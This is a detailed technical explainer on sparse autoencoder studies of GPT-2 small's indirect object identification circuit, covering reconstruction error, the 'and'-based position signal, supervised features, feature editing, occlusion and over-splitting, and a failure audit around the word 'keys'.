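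A feature circuit for the whole task would have to run from the repeated name through the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. The SAEs lose too much in reconstruction at the last two stages, so Kissane and colleagues could not trace the whole circuit.

Anthropic later had a similar problem with Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) considered using attention-output SAEs to trace the model's computation. When every layer's output is written as features, each layer adds error to the residual stream. They found that these errors accumulated until they dominated the results, so they used residual-stream SAEs instead.

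### Are name-specific features too rare?

Kissane and colleagues do not know why the middle layers did so much better than the later ones. They hypothesize that the middle layers use general features, such as "this token is a duplicate", while the later layers use a separate feature for each name, such as "the next word is Mary". There would be many more of these name features, and each would fire rarely, so an SAE would have few examples to learn it from.

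Some of their other results make this plausible. In small random samples of features from the later layers, they found a fairly large number that predict a particular name. In an SAE for a separate two-layer model, they identified 586 features, about 5% of the live ones, that seemed to predict specific tokens by induction. If a model has several families of features, each with one feature per token, an SAE might need an extremely large dictionary to represent them all.

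The hypothesis doesn't obviously explain the failure at layer 0, where the circuit's heads detect duplicates. It also hasn't been tested. A simple test would be to compare the damage on prompts with common names and prompts with rare names. If the hypothesis is right, the later SAEs should do worse on the rare names.

A larger dictionary may not help if most of its features are dead. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that attention outputs vary in fewer effective dimensions than the residual stream does, in GPT-2 and several other models. In the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, recovering 99% of the loss took 39% of the dimensions for attention outputs and 97% for the residual stream. Randomly initialised SAE features are therefore poorly matched to attention outputs. For a Llama SAE with a million features, initialising the features within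 the dimensions that vary most and changing the optimiser reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%.

### What the position signal represents

Wang and colleagues traced the position signal, which marks where the repeated name first appeared, back to the induction and duplicate-token heads. Altering the position signal in those heads' outputs caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position caused less than 8% of that drop. They did not investigate how these heads represent the position.

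The signal could be the name's position in the text, its distance from the second occurrence, or its order among the names. It could also depend on the word "and". Consider two versions of the prompt:

- **Mary first:** "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to"
- **John first:** "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to"

The repeated name comes after "and" in the first version and before it in the second. Swapping the names changes both their positions and their relation to "and", so the swap alone can't show which of these two cues the model uses.

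Kissane and colleagues looked for the answer in layer 5, where the SAE was accurate enough. At the second "John", they wrote the attention output as a sum of features plus the reconstruction error, which leaves the model's computation unchanged. They then set the features to zero one at a time. Hundreds of features fired at this position on at least one prompt, but only three reduced the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error had a minor effect by comparison.

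Features 7515 and 27535 mattered most on John-first prompts. Based on the examples that activate them most strongly, they seem to fire on a repeated token that previously came before "and". Feature 44256 mattered most on Mary-first prompts, and seems to fire on a repeated token that previously came after "and". Path patching showed that all three features affect the answer through the values of the S-inhibition heads, as expected from the known circuit.

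All three features seem to come mainly from head 5.5. This head attends to the word after the first "John" in both kinds of prompt, so its attention pattern gives little sign that it sends different signals in each. The researchers found similar features in layers 3 and 6, again by looking for those whose removal did the most damage.

At about the same time, Ge, Zhu and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small uses the same heads but different features for the two versions (*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, 2024). On their John-first prompt, the second "John" activates an induction feature that promotes "and", because "and" followed the first "John". Later heads can use this to find the name after "and", which is "Mary".

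This suggests why an induction head would produce such a signal. An induction head usually predicts the token that followed the current token last time. On John-first prompts, that token is "and", so the prediction already indicates that "John" came before "and". The explanation is less direct on Mary-first prompts, where "went" follows the first "John". Ge and colleagues base their account on one example of each version.

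### Two tests without SAEs

The descriptions of these features come from reading examples, so they might be wrong. Kissane and colleagues therefore tested the idea on the model itself, using no SAE. They took the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" and replaced them with outputs from a different prompt. The score was the share of the logit difference recovered,

(patched − zeroed) / (original − zeroed)

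where "zeroed" is the logit difference after setting these outputs to zero.

For the first test, the other prompt used different names, added text at the beginning to change their absolute positions, and added text between the two occurrences of the repeated name to change the distance between them. The only candidate signal deliberately preserved was whether the repeated name came before or after "and". The patched model recovered 93% of the logit difference.

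This rules out absolute position and distance as the main signal, but not the order of the names, since John would still be the second name after all those changes. The second test therefore replaced only "and" with "alongside". If the signal were just the order of the names, this should have made little difference, but the model recovered only about 43%.

The prompt that differed more from the original did much less damage. On its own, the first test leaves name order as a possible explanation, and the second might only show that the model handles unusual wording badly. Together, the two tests make it likely that the signal depends on "and".

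Other replacements for "and" gave similar results on the whole:

| Replacement | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 68% |
| "with" | 47% |
| "alongside" | 44% |
| comma | 35% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| "including" | 29% |

Kissane and colleagues hypothesised that only the name's position relative to "and" determines the signal, but these results don't rule out other factors. Even without "and", the model recovered 42% on average. The signal about which name repeated probably can't explain this, because it mattered little in the induction and duplicate-token heads. The model may treat some of the other words partly like "and", which would fit the high score for "plus", or it may also use the order of the names. Sentences that join the names in other ways might separate these possibilities, but a prompt that kept "and" and changed the order of the names would not, for the reason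 given above.

### Why the name mover attends to "Mary"

Features can also help explain how later heads use this signal. A head's attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, which are both linear functions of the residual stream (apart from a normalisation step). If the query and the key are each written as a sum of feature contributions, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key.

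Kissane and colleagues applied this to one path through the circuit. Attention layer 5 writes the "and" signal at the second "John", S-inhibition head 8.6 copies it to the final word, and name mover 9.9 uses it as part of its query. They examined how this path affects the score for the second of the two names at the start of the sentence.

Let a be the output of attention layer 5 and r the residual stream at the second name. Let M be the matrix that combines the weights of heads 8.6 and 9.9. The path contributes aᵀMr to the score. The SAEs give

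a = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + ε_a

r = r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + … + ε_r

where u and v are feature directions and the biases are left out. Multiplying these gives four kinds of term:

- **feature and feature:** aᵢrⱼ(uᵢᵀMvⱼ)
- **feature and error:** aᵢ(uᵢᵀMε_r)
- **error and feature:** rⱼ(ε_aᵀMvⱼ)
- **error and error:** ε_aᵀMε_r

The first kind can be read as a table of how strongly each query feature makes the head attend to each key feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same expansion for a single head, with feature pairs and biases but no error terms. It separates the part that depends only on the model's weights from the feature strengths, which vary by prompt.

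Eight feature pairs explained 62% of the variance in the IOI path's scores over 100 prompts, while all the terms that involved at least one error together explained about 15%. Each pair combines one of four query-side features with one of two key-side features. The query-side features are the three layer-5 features and a fourth, feature 3047, which also fires on duplicates that came after "and". The key-side features are from Bloom's layer-9 SAE and seem to fire on names after "and".

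The pairs had opposite effects on the two versions of the prompt. When Mary comes first, the second name is "John", and the pairs reduced attention to it, as expected of S-inhibition heads. When John comes first, the second name is "Mary", and the pairs increased attention to it. On these prompts, head 8.6 therefore works partly by increasing attention to the correct name, not only by reducing attention to the wrong one.

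This analysis uses head 8.6's exact weights to carry the layer-5 features through layer 8, so it doesn't need that layer's attention-output SAE, which did badly. Only the reconstruction errors at the two ends of the path matter.

The 15% still has limits as a measure of how much the errors matter. Variance measures only what changes between prompts, so an error that added the same amount to every score would explain none of it. The terms may also be correlated, in which case their shares don't simply add up. The figures cover only one of several paths through the circuit, and the errors could matter more in others.

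The softmax in attention also limits this analysis, with or without SAEs. It turns the scores at all positions into attention weights, so how much a head attends to "Mary" depends on the scores of the other words too. Kamath and colleagues, who later built a more general version of this method, point out that explaining one score does not fully explain the attention pattern. Their method lists the contributions at every position, but a researcher still has to look for the important competing ones by hand.

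Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, studied signals between heads without using SAEs. They used singular vectors, which are directions calculated from the heads' weight matrices, and found that a few of these directions were often enough to represent the signals that GPT-2 small's heads exchange on IOI. This method avoids SAE reconstruction error.

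### Tracing a feature back to the input

The query-key analysis explains why a head attends to a word. Kissane and colleagues also developed recursive direct feature attribution, a method for tracing what the head copies from that word. They released an online tool that lets anyone run the method on their own prompts.

The method simplifies the model by freezing two quantities, which means treating them as constants for a given prompt. The first is the attention weights, so a head's output becomes a fixed weighted sum of the value vectors at earlier positions. The second is the scale in LayerNorm, the normalisation step before each block. LayerNorm divides a vector by a number that depends on the vector itself, so freezing that number makes the step linear. Attention can then be split into separate contributions that add up exactly, without a gradient-based estimate.

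The trace goes as follows:

1. **Choose an active feature in an attention-output SAE.** Before the ReLU, and leaving out biases, its activation is w · z, where w is the feature's encoder weights. The encoder reads the true activation z, not a reconstruction, so there is no error term yet. However, if something important is in this layer's error, no feature represents it and the trace can't start from it.
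2. **Split the activation by source position.** Each head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so w · z is too. The split is exact and has no error term.
3. **Split the residual stream at one source position into features.** This uses Bloom's SAEs. The error appears as a separate item alongside the features, with its own contribution. The trace can't go back through it, because the error is not a feature with an activation to explain.
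4. **Choose one residual-stream feature and split its activation by component.** The true residual stream is exactly the sum of the embeddings and the outputs of all earlier attention blocks and MLPs, so there is again no error term.
5. **Split one of the earlier attention outputs into features.** This uses the attention-output SAE for that layer, and its error is another item that can't be traced further.
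6. **Repeat from step 1** with one of these features, treating the source position as the new destination.

Reconstruction errors limit how much of a feature's activation the trace can explain. Errors at one step do not distort the activations at the next, because tracing, unlike splicing, never runs the model on a reconstruction.

In one example, "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", a layer-3 feature at "She" gets information from "anda", the second token of "Amanda". The residual-stream features at "anda" include one for names ending in "anda" and another specifically for "Amanda".

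The reconstruction error can be large, as in a longer example that starts from a layer-10 feature at the final token of the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The word "is" contributed 0.52 to the feature's activation, "friend" 0.31, and "Dave" only 0.11. Of the 0.52 from "is", a quarter (0.13) was reconstruction error, the largest single item. The largest feature contributed 0.07.

Kissane and colleagues followed the second-largest feature, which contributed 0.06. Part of its activation came from attention layer 2, where one of the main features fires on words that follow "Dave". They concluded that information about Dave reaches the end of the sentence through "is". The trace shows such a route, but the feature they followed supplied only about 12% of what came from "is". At layer 2, roughly another quarter of the contribution was error.

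A more serious drawback of freezing the attention patterns is that it hides why a head attended where it did. Suppose a name mover attends to "Mary" with a weight of 0.8, and the value there would contribute 5 to some feature at a weight of 1. The method attributes 0.8 × 5 = 4 to "Mary". It attributes nothing to the S-inhibition heads for changing the name mover's query, even if the weight would have been close to zero without them. On IOI, a trace like this would show that the model copied "Mary" but not why the name mover attended to "Mary" rather than "John". Kamath and colleagues found that for many prompts this missing information was the most important part of the computation, which made their earlier traces with frozen attention useless.

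The trace also has to stop at every MLP, because an MLP's activation function is nonlinear even when the attention patterns are frozen. In the "Dave" example, the layer-5 MLP made the largest contribution to the residual-stream feature, 3.14, compared with 2.61 from attention layer 2. Ge and colleagues could trace through the MLPs only by replacing them with sparse approximations.

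## Testing sparse autoencoders against features built from labels

Kissane and colleagues interpreted their IOI features by reading examples, then checked the interpretation on the model. A more direct check would compare an SAE's features with the ones GPT-2 small uses, but nobody knows what those are. Makelov and colleagues therefore built a separate set of features for the IOI task from labelled prompts and measured SAEs against it. They concluded in the first version of their paper, from May 2024, that SAEs fell short of this standard, but in the version published in 2025 they concluded that some SAEs come close to it.

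### Building features from labels

IOI suits this approach because Wang and colleagues had already worked out which facts about a prompt the circuit uses. Makelov and colleagues label each prompt with three attributes: the indirect object, the subject, and the order of the two names. They then assume that an activation x anywhere in the circuit is roughly

x ≈ x̄ + u(object = Mary) + u(subject = John) + u(order = object first)

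where x̄ is the average activation over all IOI prompts. The right-hand side is the reconstruction x̂. Each feature u is a difference between two averages:

u(object = Mary) = (average of x when the indirect object is "Mary") − x̄

This isolates "Mary" because the attributes vary independently in the dataset. Prompts with "Mary" as the indirect object have almost the same mix of subjects and orders as the rest, so the subtraction removes what subject and order contribute. If an activation has no linear trace of an attribute, that attribute's features shrink towards zero as the number of prompts grows, so an irrelevant label does little harm. A redundant label does more harm because the reconstruction counts the same information twice, as it would with gender if the labels included both the name and its gender.

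Makelov and colleagues used 20,000 prompts to compute these "supervised" features for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the circuit's 26 heads. Unlike an SAE feature, a supervised feature has the same strength whenever it is present. This is reasonable for IOI because a name either is the indirect object or isn't.

The quality of the approximation depends on the labels. Labelling prompts by their first, second and third names approximated the model poorly. Labels that combined each name with its position gave almost the same reconstructions as the original three attributes.

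Makelov and colleagues also used the supervised features to find a new detail of the circuit. They split the name movers' attention scores into pairs of query and key features, and most pairs contributed almost nothing. But name mover 10.0 had a pair that reduced its attention to the indirect object, the name it is supposed to copy. Since this head also reduces attention to the subject's name, it has to rely on the order signal to tell the two apart. The other name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, don't have this pair. They seem to supply the indirect-object information in 10.0's query, since they find the name one layer earlier.

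### Does the error contain task information?

The first test measures how much the task depends on the reconstruction and how much on the error. Let D(v) be the average logit difference when v replaces the true activation x. With no intervention, D(x) is about 3.3 on these prompts. The two scores are

sufficiency = D(x̂) / D(x)

necessity = 1 − |D(x̄ + ε) − D(x̄)| / |D(x) − D(x̄)|

The sufficiency test runs the model on the reconstruction x̂ alone. The necessity test runs it on the average activation x̄ plus the error ε = x − x̂. If the error contains nothing useful for the task, adding it to the average makes no difference and the necessity score is 1. If the reconstruction equals the average, then x̄ + ε equals x and the score is 0.

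Suppose the logit difference is 3.3 normally, 0.3 after mean ablation, and 1.2 when the error is added back. The necessity score is 1 − 0.9/3.0 = 0.7, because the error alone restores 30% of what mean ablation removed. This tests whether the error contains information about a particular task, unlike Gurnee's comparison with random noise.

Makelov and colleagues trained standard L1 SAEs on the activations of individual heads, using either IOI prompts or OpenWebText. They applied the test to whole stages of the circuit at once, such as the outputs of all the S-inhibition heads. The supervised features did well on both scores. The IOI-trained SAEs did fairly well, although Makelov and colleagues at first called them significantly worse than the supervised features. The OpenWebText SAEs did clearly worse, which means their errors contained a good deal of the task information.

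| | Supervised features | SAEs trained on IOI | SAEs trained on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 20,000 prompts | 20,000 prompts | 250 million activations |
| Dictionary size | About 500 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Active features | 3 | Mostly under 25 | Mostly 2–12 |
| Recovered, relative to mean ablation | – | Over 80% of the logit difference at most locations | 40–90% of the loss on ordinary text at most locations |

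The last row compares different quantities, so the two SAE columns show only how well each set did on its own kind of text. The poor result for the OpenWebText SAEs may also partly reflect their quality. Between 20% and 90% of their features were dead, and Makelov and colleagues did not tune them exhaustively. By contrast, Kissane and colleagues' SAEs, which covered whole attention layers, preserved the IOI logit difference in six of the twelve layers.

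### Editing an activation with few features

If features separate the attributes properly, a researcher should be able to change one attribute and leave the others alone. With supervised features, changing the indirect object from "Mary" to "Mike" takes one subtraction and one addition:

x_edited = x − u(object = Mary) + u(object = Mike)

The ideal result is the activation the model would have had if the prompt had contained "Mike" instead of "Mary". Edit accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model predicts the same next token with the edited activation patched in as with the ideal one.

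An SAE may have several features for "Mary", so Makelov and colleagues search for the best ones to swap. Let x_s be the original activation and x_t the one from the changed prompt. The search picks a set R of features to remove from x_s and a set A of features to add from x_t, with at most k features in total, to minimise

‖x_s − Σ_R fᵢdᵢ + Σ_A f′ᵢdᵢ − x_t‖

where f and f′ are the feature strengths on the two prompts. Trying every combination would take too long, so they use a greedy algorithm. The edit starts from the true activation and so leaves the reconstruction error in place. If the error contains information about "Mary", swapping features can't remove it.

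High accuracy alone would not show that the features separate the attributes. With 216 names, there are 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 combinations of indirect object, subject and order. An SAE with one feature for each combination could make any edit perfectly by swapping one feature for another, but every swap would replace the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. The weight of feature i is

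fᵢdᵢ · (x̂ − b_dec) / ‖x̂ − b_dec‖²

and the weights of all active features add up to 1. For three perpendicular features with strengths 3, 2 and 1, the weights are 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14, or about 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. Removing the strongest feature thus removes almost two-thirds of the reconstruction.

The expected effect of an edit depends on the stage of the circuit:

| Stage | Attribute edited | Expected effect |
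|---|---|---|
| Outputs of duplicate-token and induction heads | Order | Disrupts the signal to avoid "John" |
| Values or outputs of S-inhibition heads | Order | Disrupts the same signal |
| Name movers' queries | Order | Directs attention to the wrong name |
| Name movers' queries and keys together | Order | Little change, since the two still match |
| Name movers' outputs | Indirect object | Changes the predicted name |

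In the first version, Makelov and colleagues found that supervised edits agreed with the true ones more than 80% of the time at every stage. This excludes edits to the subject's name, which are uninformative because making no edit often gives the same prediction. The IOI-trained SAEs could edit the order and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but needed to change more features. The OpenWebText SAEs often needed to change 32 or more features, and these edits sometimes removed nearly the whole reconstruction. At some stages, even changing 32 features was not enough.

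They also trained SAEs on IOI prompts with the feature directions frozen at their random starting values. These did much worse than the ordinary IOI-trained SAEs but about as well as the OpenWebText ones. So features learned from ordinary text were no more useful for editing IOI activations than random directions with an encoder trained on IOI prompts.

### How the conclusion changed

A month later, in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) called their original choice of SAEs, which was based on sparsity and logit difference recovered, "unfair to SAEs". This time they used newer training methods and saved 14 checkpoints for each of four L1 penalties. From the resulting 56 SAEs at each location, they chose the one whose edits came closest to the true activations.

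They also tried gated SAEs, which avoid shrinkage. When only two features were changed, gated SAEs nearly matched the supervised features' accuracy, though their edits removed more of the activation. Standard L1 SAEs did much worse. TopK SAEs did better than gated SAEs in most comparisons, with k fixed at 3 and only the final checkpoint used. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) also reported that TopK SAEs almost matched the supervised features. The published version of the original paper describes both gated and TopK SAEs as competitive.

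Choosing an SAE by how closely its edits match the true activations gives it an advantage on a test of editing. This probably isn't the main reason for the improvement, since the TopK SAEs did best even though their checkpoint and sparsity weren't chosen this way. But setting k to 3 relied on knowing that three attributes matter. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* did not test the training changes separately, so it is unclear how much each one helped.

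The successful SAEs were also all trained on IOI prompts, in which little varies except the names, their order, and a few places and objects. The later results therefore don't overturn the finding that OpenWebText SAEs were poor at editing. Two smaller experiments by Makelov and colleagues fit this distinction:

- **Greater-than in GPT-2 small:** They trained L1 SAEs on prompts that ask for a later year. Swapping as few as two features gave the same prediction as the true edit 90% of the time, compared with 38% for no edit.
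- **A choice of two words in a small story model:** The prompt describes a child who loves an animal and a sport, and ends with "really loved both". They trained TopK SAEs on the model's general training text. Changing two to eight features did not achieve the full effect of a supervised edit.

The second experiment used a different model with only four layers, so it doesn't establish what a TopK SAE trained on OpenWebText would do in GPT-2 small.

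Among the IOI-trained SAEs, sparsity predicted successful edits better than logit difference recovered did. Success was measured by how close the edited activations were to the true ones, not by the model's prediction. This doesn't mean that a sparser SAE is always better, because most of the SAEs compared may not have been sparse enough. By the end of training, the strongest L1 penalty left about 3 or 4 features active and the weakest about 20 to 30. The supervised reconstruction uses 3, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument would suggest is roughly the correct L0 for this task.

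### Do the features match simple descriptions?

The third test compares the prompts on which a feature fires with the prompts that fit a description, such as "the indirect object is Mary". Precision is the share of the feature's prompts that fit the description, and recall is the share of fitting prompts on which the feature fires. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

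Suppose 100 prompts have "Mary" as the indirect object, and a feature fires on 60 of them and on 20 other prompts. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is about 0.67. If F1 is at least 0.8, precision and recall are both at least two-thirds. However, F1 doesn't measure how strongly a feature fires, and a feature with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.02 scores only about 0.04, even if it is informative when it fires.

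Makelov and colleagues considered single attributes, combinations such as "the subject is John and comes first", and groups of names. Many features in both kinds of SAE matched one of these well. In the OpenWebText SAEs, the number of features with a good match ranged from 25 to 1,176, depending on the location. The matches also fit the known roles of the heads. Duplicate-token heads had features for the repeated name, and the name movers' outputs had features for the indirect object.

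Some of the descriptions are not natural categories. One feature in the output of name mover 9.9 matches only "Ashley", with an F1 of 0.95. Another, with an F1 of 0.86, matches a group of 23 names that includes Elijah, Eric and Emma, but also Andrew and Dave.

To test whether well-matched features matter to the model, Makelov and colleagues kept or removed features with an F1 of at least 0.6 in the IOI-trained SAEs' part of the activation. Keeping only these features often preserved much of the task performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. Edits restricted to the features that best matched the attribute were less accurate than edits chosen by the free search, but still had a real effect. The OpenWebText SAEs again needed many features, even though many of their features had good descriptions. A clear description of a feature therefore doesn't show that the feature alone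 can control the attribute described.

### Feature occlusion

An SAE can fail to learn a feature for an attribute that the model uses if the same activation also contains a somewhat stronger attribute. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. Their example is the query of name mover 10.0, which represents both the indirect object and the subject. The model uses both, since removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5.

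They trained SAEs on these queries with a wide range of settings, using 100,000 prompts. The table gives the share of names for which some feature had an F1 of at least 0.5.

| L1 coefficient | Indirect objects, 1,024 features | Indirect objects, 8,192 features | Subjects, 1,024 features | Subjects, 8,192 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 63% | 1% | 6% |
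| 1.0 | 81% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The supervised features for indirect objects are slightly longer than those for subjects. To test whether this difference affects which features SAEs learn, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect-object feature from each activation before training. The SAEs then learned fewer features for indirect objects and more for subjects.

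A toy model gave a similar result. Each artificial activation was the sum of two random directions, one from a set of longer directions and one from a set of shorter ones, with average lengths matching those in head 10.0. SAEs easily found a feature for each longer direction but had more trouble with the shorter ones. The difference disappeared at lower F1 thresholds, so the SAEs had probably learned something about the shorter directions without learning a clean feature for each one.

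The L1 loss may be one reason. By the shrinkage formula, representing a feature of strength a lowers the loss by (a − λ/2)². With λ = 1, the reduction is 6.25 for a strength of 3 but only 4 for a strength of 2.5, so a feature that is 17% weaker lowers the loss by 36% less. This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger dictionaries had more than enough room for both sets of names.

Because of occlusion, someone tracing a circuit through the features in this query could conclude that the head uses the indirect object's name and hardly uses the subject's, even though removing either has about the same effect. The information about the subject might be in the reconstruction error or scattered across features that don't match any one name.

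### Over-splitting

The order of the names has only two values, so two features should be enough to represent it, but the SAEs learned ten or more in the same queries. Each fired on a small set of prompts with the same order, and the sets mostly didn't overlap or have any clear meaning. This over-splitting differs from ordinary feature splitting, where the narrower features are still easy to describe.

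SAEs trained from different random seeds or on different prompts learned order features that were more alike than chance would predict, which is evidence against overfitting as the cause. Makelov and colleagues also built a toy model in which over-splitting lowers the loss even with unlimited data. Its activations have 100 dimensions and form two equally common clusters, centred on μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. Each activation is its cluster's centre plus random noise with a variance of 1 in every dimension.

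The natural solution has one feature for each cluster, along μ and −μ. These two features can capture at most about 5% of an activation's average squared length, because the centre contributes only 4 to it and the noise contributes 100. An SAE with 1,000 features whose directions were drawn at random from the same two clusters can also reconstruct some of the noise, and it had a lower total loss than the two-feature solution at every L1 penalty tested. Trained SAEs with many features also settled on solutions like the 1,000-feature one.

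An over-split SAE can still do well on the editing test, because the search may choose different features for each prompt. But in a circuit built from many prompts, one binary signal would appear as many rarely active nodes. Ablating any one of them would have little average effect, so a researcher who ranks features by that effect could miss the signal.

### The attributes are a human choice

A different set of features could describe the same activations equally well. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a dictionary in which each feature stands for a pair of names and each name belongs to two pairs, so a name is the sum of two features. Changing a name then takes more feature swaps than with supervised features, and each feature has low precision for any single name, but the dictionary might still separate names from their order. They think both kinds of SAE learned something closer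 to this than to one feature per name. The free search allows for such dictionaries, but it tests only edits to attributes that people chose. It could therefore underrate an SAE whose features capture other attributes, a risk Makelov and colleagues raise in the first version of their paper.

Passing the tests also doesn't prove that the supervised features are the model's own variables. Every prompt in the main dataset joins the two names with "and", so the order label also records which name comes before "and". Kissane and colleagues found that the model's signal depends heavily on that word. A supervised feature for order would work equally well on these prompts whether the model represents the order of the names or their position relative to "and".

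The method is also hard to extend to other behaviours. Makelov and colleagues knew which labels to use because IOI has a fixed sentence structure and a circuit that researchers had already studied in detail. Editing a single attribute at a few heads, as in their greater-than experiment, takes less preparation but tests much less of the circuit. For open-ended text, they suggest starting from concept directions that other methods can generate in large numbers.

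## A feature that predicts failure but does not cause it

Makelov and colleagues chose which attributes to look for before examining any features. A researcher who doesn't know what to look for can instead compare which features fire on prompts the model gets right and on prompts it gets wrong. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi did this for GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They found a feature that strongly predicted failure, but removing it did not help the model.

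### The audit

The experiment used 300 prompts generated from four sentence templates, with 29 names, eight places and eight objects. A prompt counted as a success if the first word the model produced was the indirect object's name. GPT-2 small succeeded on 239 prompts, or 79.7%.

This test is stricter than the one Wang and colleagues used, which compared only the two names. In the audit, a completion such as "the" counts as a failure even if the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The model almost always passed Wang and colleagues' test, but the right name's average probability in their data was only 49%.

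Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran Bloom's SAE on the residual stream at the input to layer 8 and averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens. For each feature, they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between its averages on failed and successful prompts divided by the standard deviation within the two groups. An absolute value of 0.8 is conventionally considered large, and 105 features exceeded it.

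Feature 17,491 came first, with a d of 2.93. Its average activation was 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. Neuronpedia's automatic labels describe it as a feature for cryptographic keys, and one of the eight objects in the prompts was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%), but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

The averaging window makes this kind of match more likely. If a prompt ends with "gave the keys to", the last three tokens are "the", "keys" and "to", so the average includes the object.

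The label may also be too narrow. The feature promotes tokens such as "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding". Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi associate these with cryptography, but each also forms a word when added to "key", as in "keystroke". The feature may simply respond to the word "key", in which case there is no sign that the model confused door keys with encryption keys.

### Three controls

Their first explanation was that the feature interferes with the IOI computation and leads the model to predict the wrong name. They tested this in three ways.

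The most direct test was to remove the feature by subtracting its contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the residual stream at every position. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy on the 45 "keys" prompts should have risen. Instead, it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt. Accuracy on the other prompts did not change.

They also trained classifiers to predict failure from different inputs and scored each one by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random failed prompt as more likely to fail than a random successful one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

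| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 | 0.839 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw residual stream | 0.929 |

The SAE features predicted failure about as well as the raw activations did. This comparison is weak evidence about what causes the failures, but it shows that the top features are similar. A classifier that only checked for "the keys" would score (42/61 + 236/239)/2, or 0.838. Feature 17,491 scores no higher, and neither do the top ten features together, so all ten probably carry the same information.

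Finally, they repeated the audit with five random seeds, including the original one. The failure rate on "keys" prompts stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original run. The features that replaced it had ranked second, third and fifth in that run, and the whole top ten had d values between 2.66 and 2.93. The change in ranking therefore mostly shows that the audit can't distinguish between features that fire on the same word, and it is weak evidence against feature 17,491 in particular.

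### What the failed ablation rules out

The ablation shows only that removing this one feature at layer 8 is not enough to fix the failures. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that the cause could involve several features or an earlier layer.

A joint effect is plausible because nine other features had effect sizes similar to that of feature 17,491. They could compensate for its loss, much as the backup name movers do for the name movers. Feature 17,491 fired about eight times as strongly on failed prompts as any of the other nine, so ablating it removed the largest activation. But a feature's effect also depends on how sensitive later layers are to its direction.

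The effect could also come from the reconstruction error, which remains when fᵢdᵢ is subtracted from the true activation. Because of shrinkage, the subtraction probably left some of the feature's own direction behind. The error may also contain information about "keys" that no feature represents.

Attention heads before layer 8 may have copied the relevant information to the final position in another form. Neuronpedia lists a layer 4 feature with nearly the same labels, which suggests that information about the word is available well before layer 8.

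Accuracy also misses changes that don't alter the model's top prediction. If the ablation raised the probability of "Mary" from 10% to 30% but another word stayed at 40%, the prompt would still count as a failure. The other word could be "the" rather than the wrong name. In a demonstration for TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, GPT-2 small completes a prompt about a bottle of milk by giving "Mary" a probability of 70%, "the" 4.7% and "John" 4.5%. After "gave the keys to", "the" may be a much more natural continuation. If most of the failures come from predicting a word other than the two names, the IOI circuit could be working normally. Measuring the logit difference between the names would help to test this.

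A more informative experiment would replace "the keys" with "the ball" in each prompt and copy the layer-8 activation at "ball" into the original run at "keys". This would change all the features and the reconstruction error together. If accuracy recovered, the researcher could look for the part responsible. If it didn't, the cause would probably be at another position or in an earlier layer.

### Why firing patterns don't determine effects

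The same problem affects any method that selects features by their activations. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that activations and outputs on unmodified prompts do not, in general, determine what an intervention on a feature will do.

Suppose two features always fire together and with the same strength:

| Prompt | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
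|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The output could be f₁, f₂ or 3f₁ − 2f₂. More generally, it could be

t f₁ + (1 − t) f₂

for any number t. All of these fit the data perfectly, but removing feature 1 on prompt C changes the output by −2t. That is −2 in the first case, 0 in the second and −6 in the third, and if t is negative, the output rises. More prompts don't help unless the two features vary separately. In the audit, feature 17,491 could be feature 1, and any of the others that fire on "keys" could be feature 2.

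More generally, ordinary prompts only show how the output changes along directions in which their activations differ. One can add a linear term to the output function that is zero on every observed activation but has any slope in an unobserved direction, and the data would stay the same. So if an intervention moves activations partly in an unobserved direction on average, its first-order effect could be any positive or negative number. Correlations, Cohen's d and every other score calculated from the same data therefore can't determine that effect, unless something else known about the model rules out the extra term.

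In Guo and colleagues' experiments, almost all of a typical intervention lay outside the observed directions, largely because they compared prompts within groups that shared the same answer and length. No group had more than 11 prompts, so the observed differences covered at most 10 dimensions, though a larger sample would cover more.

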